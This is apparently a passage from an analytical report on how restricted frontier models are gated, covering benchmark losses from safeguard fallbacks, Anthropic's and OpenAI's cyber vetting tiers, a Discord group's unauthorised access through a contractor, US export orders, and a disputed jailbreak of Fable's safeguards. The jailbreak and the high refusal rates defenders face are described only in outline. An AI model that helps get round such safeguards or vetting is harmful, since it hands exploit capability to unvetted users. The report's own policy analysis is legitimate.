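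This illustration applies the Terminal-Bench-Science scores of Mythos 5.2 (75.3) and Opus 5.5 (58.7) to every field and uses invented fallback rates. If 1% of a software developer's work falls back to Opus 5.5, the developer's average score is 0.99 × 75.3 + 0.01 × 58.7, or 75.1. If 60% of a biologist's work falls back, the biologist's average is 0.40 × 75.3 + 0.60 × 58.7, or 65.3, which is about ten points lower for the same price.

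This example understates the biologist's loss, because Fable 5.2 falls back to models weaker than Opus 5.5, the best Opus model. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored only 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science. With that as the fallback score, the developer still gets 74.8, but the biologist drops to 47.5.

The biologist can avoid part of this loss by choosing Opus 5.5 for work that she expects Fable to flag. That brings her back to about 65 if Opus 5.5 accepts the request, which it may not, because Opus models have their own safeguards. She could also use GPT-6 Astra, which scored 68.1% on the same test, though OpenAI may restrict the same questions. A realistic value for b is therefore the score of the best model that will accept the request, and a user who knows the market will lose less than one who accepts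 the automatic switch.

The formula has weights because most people work in more than one field. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on data analysis, with 2% of it flagged, and half on virology, with 95% flagged. With Opus 5 as the fallback, the two halves score 74.4 and 31.3, and her overall result is 52.8. That average is not much use to her, because she has nearly the full model for one half of her job and hardly any of it for the other.

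The formula also gives a rough estimate of the fallback rate in Anthropic's own test. If Opus 5 took over the flagged tasks, and those tasks were typical of the rest, a 0.7-point loss implies a rate of about 1.5%. Terminal-Bench-Science includes life-science tasks, so the classifiers must have let most of them through. The near-tie between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 therefore suggests that the public version gives up little for physicists and for biologists who analyse data, but it is weak evidence about virology or drug design.

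An important weakness of the estimate is that it assumes flagged work is no harder than the rest and that losing a tenth of the work means losing a tenth of the value. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. paddo argues that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. If that is right, an average gap between the models understates the loss, because people pay for Fable mainly to get the hardest tasks done. A long project can also fail because of one bad step.

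### Ordinary work, where Opus sometimes wins

Anthropic's claim holds up well for most office work and programming. The 2% fallback rate on professional tasks and the tiny change in the Vals AI index support it. So do the Toolathlon results, where the classifiers diverted 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts to Opus 4.8 and ended four more. Even if those four had all succeeded, Fable 5.1's score would have risen only from 77.8% to 79.0%, still below Opus 5's 80.6%. In June, Mowshowitz described a "step change" in his own use of Fable 5, which could help with things he had not bothered to ask earlier models.

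The Toolathlon result also raises doubt about the word "strongest". Fable is in a class above Opus, but Opus models have beaten it on several tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%. The safeguards cannot explain this, because Mythos 5 scored only about 45%. In late July, the best Claude model for that kind of work was Opus 5, which anybody could buy, so approval for Mythos 5 would not have helped.

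Office work followed a similar pattern. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 by 146 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a lead that size means winning about 70% of them. By September, Fable 5.1 had drawn level with Opus 5, doing better on analysis and worse on presentation.

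In November, whether Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 did better on AA-Briefcase depended on how the test was scored. Opus had the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785, which means it would win about 52% of comparisons with Fable. Fable met more of the graders' written criteria, 66.1% to 61.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, scoring 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. An office worker without access to Mythos is missing very little, and might reasonably choose a model other than Fable.

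### Security work

Security professionals lose some capability, and how much depends on which part of the job they do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on finding flaws in open-source programs and exploiting them. Three models were about equally good at finding flaws, with Mythos 5.1 making some progress in 78.7% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The gap was much larger at turning a flaw into a serious exploit, where Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four.

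Mythos 5.1 also outperformed Opus 5 in a test of building working exploits from known Firefox crashes. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, while Opus 5 succeeded in 131.

Since September, the public version, Fable, has been able to search source code for flaws, a task in which the strongest model has little advantage. It withholds exploit writing, in which the advantage is large. A company that wants to check its own code before release may hardly notice the restriction. But a penetration tester, who has to show a client that an attacker could really get in, gets no more from Fable than from Opus 4.8.

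Fallbacks affect even routine security work. According to Anthropic's help page, Fable can assist with it, but users "should expect high fallback rates". The 95% figure is close to irrelevant for people who do this work, and it would be misleading to say that they have the strongest system.

### Life sciences

Professional biologists are in a similar position, because Anthropic limits them to its Opus models unless it has vetted them. The company's September tests compare Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, so they give a rough idea of how much capability unvetted biologists give up.

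| Task | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | +9.1 |
| Analysing gene activity across a tissue sample | 77.6% | 72.5% | +5.1 |
| Generating new protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | +3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | +3.5 |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 49.3% | 47.7% | +1.6 |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 61.9% | 60.6% | +1.3 |
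| Ranking protein designs for testing | 49.3% | 48.0% | +1.3 |
| Biological data puzzles that experts solved | 90.3% | 91.4% | −1.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Biological data puzzles that experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

Mythos scored higher than Opus 5 on seven of the ten tests, and its average lead across all ten was 1.4 points. The smaller differences may well be noise. On these results, a biologist sent back to Opus 5 in September lost little capability.

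But these problems are mostly self-contained, and the gap was much wider on long research tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. In drug design, Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that is typical for the field.

The capability lost in a fallback has probably grown since then. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test in November, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, while flagged biology requests to Fable 5.2 still went to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 came close to Mythos 5.2 at 82.6%, but Anthropic had turned off its safeguards for the test. A drug designer with an ordinary subscription therefore cannot count on that level of performance from either Fable or Opus.

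## How vetted users get the restricted version

Developers vet users in advance because a classifier cannot tell from a request whether the user has permission to attack a system. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic picked a few dozen organisations and gave them a model that nobody else could buy. OpenAI let anyone doing security work apply for an identity check, and relaxed the safeguards on models it already sold for those who passed.

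### A hand-picked list and an open application

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, together with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to make the preview generally available. A draft post that Anthropic accidentally made public described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) counted "some 40-plus" members at the start, while Anthropic later put the number at roughly 50.

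On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members are in more than 15 countries and include industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Many of them maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

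If only a few organisations can have the model, this is a sensible way to choose them. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in its software, everyone who uses that software benefits, including people who will never have Mythos. But a regional hospital or an independent researcher could not get access, however good their reasons. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 members with access were at most 0.1% of that number.

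OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate defenders. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

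In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for clear, objective criteria and says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It reads like a reply to the Glasswing announcement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

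In practice the two programmes differed less than this suggests. OpenAI's most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went at first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The thousands of verified individuals got existing models with fewer interruptions. This was useful, but a smaller privilege than Glasswing members had, since Mythos Preview was more capable than anything the public could buy.

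An identity check shows who someone is, which makes them easier to trace and ban, but it can't show what they intend to do. A larger programme also has more accounts that thieves could steal. If each account had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, with 200 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. A programme limited to 200 organisations would still have 5,000 accounts if each organisation had 25 users.

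Both approaches gave AI companies unusual influence over another industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the companies make money from hacking abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

### The three tiers of Anthropic's programme

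Until October 6, Anthropic provided Mythos through Glasswing and relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models through a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It then combined the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

This gave many more people a chance of using the restricted version. In April, Mythos was available to about 50 organisations. Since October, a freelance bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription has been able to apply for it. The table lists the rules as of early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants.

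| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
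| Eligible plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on the review of every application |

Users on the free plan cannot join at any tier. Some activities stay off limits to everyone, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

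Defense Access requires the least evidence. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also declare that its staff use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, logins must also use a method that a fake website cannot capture, and long-lived API keys will no longer be allowed.

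For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof that the applicant does offensive security work professionally. A company with its own red team (staff who test its systems by attacking them) has to document its security programme with a current security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply staff certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Government red teams follow the same rules but don't have to document the security programme.

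The security controls are stricter too. Besides replacing keys weekly and using the stronger kind of login, the organisation must have background checks, company email accounts, devices it controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

Specialized Access is meant for very few organisations. An applicant must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids by attacking them, and describe what it cannot do under Red Team Access. Operating such a system is not enough to qualify. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists flight operating systems, telecom networks and interbank transfer systems among the intended targets.

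Existing Glasswing members move into this top tier without new approval for the models they already use. A newcomer doing the same work must go through a joint review with the US government, and the review has no target date. The companies that Anthropic hand-picked in the spring have therefore kept a considerable advantage under the new rules.

What a user can do depends more on the access tier than on the name of the model. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Defense Access does not cover attacks of this kind, so Anthropic intended the low success rate. Somebody with Defense Access can therefore truthfully claim to have Mythos and still be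 unable to do most offensive work with it.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on tasks their tier allows. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply.

### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical firm illustrates what the rules mean for a small business. The firm is based in Portugal and has operated for two years. Four of its six employees test clients' systems, and it wants to use Mythos to write exploits during these penetration tests.

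The firm's Team plan is eligible only for Defense Access, so it first has to set up an API account or move to an Enterprise plan. Approval doesn't carry over between accounts, so an administrator has to apply from the account the testers will use.

Next comes the evidence. A testing firm can qualify with any one of four proofs:

- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign entries in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws
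- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security teams
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue
- an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO

The catalogue credits the founder by name with finding several flaws. Anthropic wants the proof in the firm's name, so her credits don't count.

The firm falls back on the rules for smaller companies, which have four requirements. A company must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and supply a recent client reference, redacted report or statement of work. This firm meets all four. A rival that opened eight months ago would be too new to qualify, however skilled its staff, unless it could get one of the proofs on the first list. The quickest way to do that would probably be to find and report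 a new flaw in its own name.

The security controls could be more trouble than the paperwork. Two of the testers work on their own laptops and the firm has never run background checks, so it has to fix both problems before it can honestly sign the declaration. It also can't bring in a freelancer for a busy month, because it may add only members of the team named in its application.

The review should take two weeks, but Anthropic says demand is causing delays. In the meantime, the firm will receive Defense Access if it qualifies. Defense Access helps the firm confirm flaws but doesn't cover the penetration tests that clients pay for.

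Full approval at the Red Team tier covers only the firm's own code and systems, though the firm mainly works for clients. To use Claude for that work, it needs a second approval, for what Anthropic calls a managed service, and it can apply only after passing the first review. The target for the second review is about a week. The firm's own staff must operate Claude, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have checked. Clients can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers.

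The firm also has to consider client confidentiality, because Anthropic requires data retention in the programme. A bank, for example, may not want details of its weaknesses stored on another company's servers. Organisations with an exemption can avoid retention for internal work, but the help page does not extend the exemption to work for clients. The planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may eventually solve this for eligible organisations, as customers would hold the records themselves.

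If everything goes to schedule, the firm waits at least three weeks from its first application to its first client job. A business that plans ahead can tolerate that wait. A firm that applies because a client has just had a break-in will get the full version too late, but Defense Access might come in time to help with the investigation if Anthropic also approves the client work.

Selling software built on the model is harder. In October, Anthropic was reviewing only managed services. By December, it also accepted applications for products in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but only at the Defense tier and with data retention turned on. It was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers send the model their own requests.

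### OpenAI's tiers, from GPT-5.4-Cyber to Astra

GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It could also analyse compiled software without the source code. Malware specialists do this routinely, but Anthropic's public models still block it.

In May OpenAI set out three levels of access for its next model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. A user asks for a working exploit to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer alternatives. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies with the request for a live test and builds the tools for it.

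The example draws sensible distinctions between explaining a flaw, attacking a practice machine and attacking a real one. But the approach depends heavily on vetting, since OpenAI has to trust that it approved the right person and that its monitoring will reveal any mistake.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login.

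| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval gave users almost no benefit for this kind of work. It removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused because OpenAI had trained it to. The figures are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for, such as malware analysis and incident response.

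They also measure willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. On a harder exploit test, Sol with Blue access did better under the standard step limit. Red users mainly gained permission, along with a modest and uneven improvement in ability.

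The arrival of GPT-6 Astra complicated this. Late-November guidance from OpenAI gives a different answer for each generation of model.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
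| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few have Red access as an exception. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as any other customer. She has to use an older or weaker model to get fewer refusals.

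OpenAI's August post offered both tiers to approved individuals, but the company closed Red to them within about four months. That is odd for a programme that began by objecting to central decisions about who may defend themselves, though OpenAI had a reason to become stricter, since it rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Anthropic started with a hand-picked list and now lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, so the two companies have more or less changed places on individual access to their strongest models.

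According to OpenAI, individual applicants must be adults with an eligible paid plan, register at least two secure ways to sign in, own a physical security key and then pass an identity check. OpenAI turns off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so a user who loses the keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Completing all the steps doesn't guarantee approval.

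OpenAI's rules on client work differ from Anthropic's. An approved organisation may test systems it doesn't own if it has explicit permission, which seems to let a penetration-testing firm start client work without a second application. But the approved organisation may not give its customers access to Daybreak or build it into anything they use. Companies that want to do either must go through a separate partner programme.

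### A separate gate for biology

Biologists go through a separate approval process from cybersecurity users. Anthropic vets them through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has a special access programme for biology and a life-science model, GPT-Rosalind.

Keeping the programmes separate makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show that somebody can handle a virus safely. It also limits the damage if an attacker gains access to an approved account. But separation makes access harder for people whose work spans both fields. For example, a team that secures the software in a gene-sequencing laboratory might need both approvals, and would still have to find out which version of the model accepts questions that combine the two fields.

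Vetting is probably harder in biology. A penetration tester can show a contract in which the owner of a system agrees to the attack. Nobody can give similar consent for research that might make a virus more dangerous, because it could put anyone at risk. The reviewer has to judge the researcher, the institution and the project, and a mistake could do much more harm than the theft of a database.

### Whom the checks favour

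Red Team Access is already taking longer than its two-week target. Delays matter because attackers don't wait for approval, and some will use models with no such checks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders who stay on the public versions run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

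The evidence Anthropic asks for is also easier for large companies in rich countries to provide. A listed company already has an annual report and a security certificate. Two of the accreditations Anthropic names for testing firms are national government schemes, CHECK in Britain and FedRAMP in the United States. A firm in Kenya could have equally good testers but no credentials that a reviewer in California would recognise.

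Anthropic's separate route for small firms needs no accreditation, and anyone can earn a credit in the CVE catalogue by finding and reporting a flaw. Earning one is a better test of skill than most certificates. Independent researchers are worse off because they cannot get past Anthropic's first tier, whatever evidence they provide, and OpenAI admits them to its second tier only in rare cases.

An applicant's location can also count against it. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel an organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but the wording is so broad that a rejected firm couldn't tell whether the reason was its paperwork,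 its clients or its country.

Even a public body in a friendly country can lose access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a US order shut down other versions of Mythos in June, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off.

The selection criteria are clearest in the middle of Anthropic's scheme, where a testing firm can check its documents against a list. Selection above that level is much more discretionary. Anthropic disclosed the general standard for Glasswing but not how it compared candidates. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which can be interpreted very broadly. Some vagueness is defensible, because criminals could use a precise public checklist to learn exactly what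 to fake, but it also makes favouritism hard for outsiders to notice.

Favouritism is a reasonable worry because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products. Anthropic decides which security vendors may build on Mythos while selling its own scanner, Claude Security. OpenAI has much the same conflict of interest with Codex Security. The conflict exists even if neither company ever turns down a rival because of it. OpenAI does state that a contract or purchase alone cannot guarantee access to Daybreak, which rules out the most blatant favouritism.

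### Results without access to the model

Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without passing any of these checks. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the tools they sell. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, when a user can steer the model towards something harmful. An attacker can do much less with a tool that only returns suggested patches.

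Products that run Mythos in the background could reach far more people than vetting does. A hospital with two technicians is unlikely to apply for Red Team Access and wouldn't know what to do with it, but it may already pay for a product that could use the model this way. But the hospital would get only what the product's maker decided to offer. It couldn't ask a follow-up question or use the model on a problem nobody foresaw.

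Cost also keeps people out, particularly the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. In October, it added free, regular scans by its strongest models for open-source projects that opt in, and a programme that sends engineers to help the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

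In June, OpenAI wrote that defensive abilities at the frontier "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Free scans and patches spread the benefits of those abilities, but the few organisations that have the model or the product built on it still choose what to scan and how.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the forum as a Discord chat and reported that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor.

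Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems, Tech Brew reported. Anthropic did not confirm the details of the report in its statement. Those details came from documents and a person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

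If the account is right, the group got in through a supplier without having to deceive Anthropic's reviewers, and the selection of Glasswing members could not have prevented this. The users reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, but that is not very reassuring, since it was their choice and no safeguard is known to have enforced it. Tech Brew's headline drew an awkward contrast between the group's access and that of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which did not yet have the model.

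The newer rules deal with some of this risk. Physical security keys make it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page. Frequently replacing API keys limits how long a leaked one stays useful. OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

These measures do less to stop an approved person from sharing or misusing access. To address that problem, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on user numbers, but only at the two upper tiers. At the Defense tier, approval for a Team plan covers every user on it, including people who do no security work. Anthropic can check some settings itself, and its API console keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. For other requirements, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration.

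## How governments decide who may use a model

Under the vetting programmes, developers choose who can use their models, but a government can overrule them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new flagship model to about 20 customers. Congress had not written a law specifically for either situation.

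### The June order and its reversal

Anthropic released the two versions on June 9. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models, though they could still use older ones such as Opus 4.8.

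On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to a second letter. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500. The administration had not publicly explained how it chose them, as Nordqvist noted in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

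Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could buy the version with more. This suggests that the government's main concern was who the users were, rather than how well the safeguards worked.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but Anthropic had restored it only to the US organisations the government approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with officials about the other members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for tests and research.

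### How using a model can count as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

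Because the regulations cover knowledge, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American firm shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in its Texas office, the law can treat that as an export to France, known as a deemed export, because she could take that knowledge home. The rule doesn't apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents.

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the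 world. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to issue these letters.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two powers cited in the letter. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason. But the order also covered users in Britain and Canada, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on such grounds.

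The other power lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of the House asked whether Commerce had first completed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires.

Even if both powers apply to AI models, they help the government only if a person who sends Fable a prompt receives an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers what the government might be controlling. The weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees and no ordinary customers.

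Another possibility is that the export is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory fits the security concern quite well and avoids the problem of whether the user receives anything. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

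BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use, so House members presumably thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory can use distillation, training its own model on Fable's answers, to gain some of the technology without seeing the weights. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original source. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should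 change the answer for a model.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left open whether the order was legal. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

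Anthropic cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 even though Lutnick's order did not forbid them to use it. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A hosted service has a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, but none of these shows citizenship. Judging by location would misclassify an American on holiday in Paris as foreign and a French student in Ohio as American.

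Business customers are even harder to check. A company may connect Fable to its programming tools with a single API key, which hundreds of employees then use without logging in to Anthropic. Some of those employees may be foreign, and the company may have passed the service on to its own customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for every internal tool or automated agent that might send requests to the two models, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model.

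A quick nationality check would not have solved the problem either. Suppose a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and the check is right 99% of the time. It would still let through 500,000 foreign users, and each could be a violation. A general shutdown was the safe choice because the developer faced penalties for serving a foreigner by mistake but none, under this order, for cutting off an American.

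The June 26 exemption named organisations and covered their foreign staff, so nobody had to check users' nationality. This was practical for Mythos 5, which was used by a small set of vetted organisations, but would not have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could buy. An approved list is much easier to administer than a nationality rule, but it favours institutions that officials already know and excludes individuals.

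Developers could prepare for the next order by collecting proof of nationality when people sign up. Americans might then keep their access while everyone else lost it. This would disrupt the developer less, but it might make such orders more likely, because the government would face fewer complaints at home. In June the shutdown affected American businesses too, which gave officials a reason to end it quickly.

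### Whether the bypass justified the order

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed it could bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result of the bypass as close to a working cyberweapon, and the order as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power.

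Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if one such jailbreak were enough to recall a model, frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

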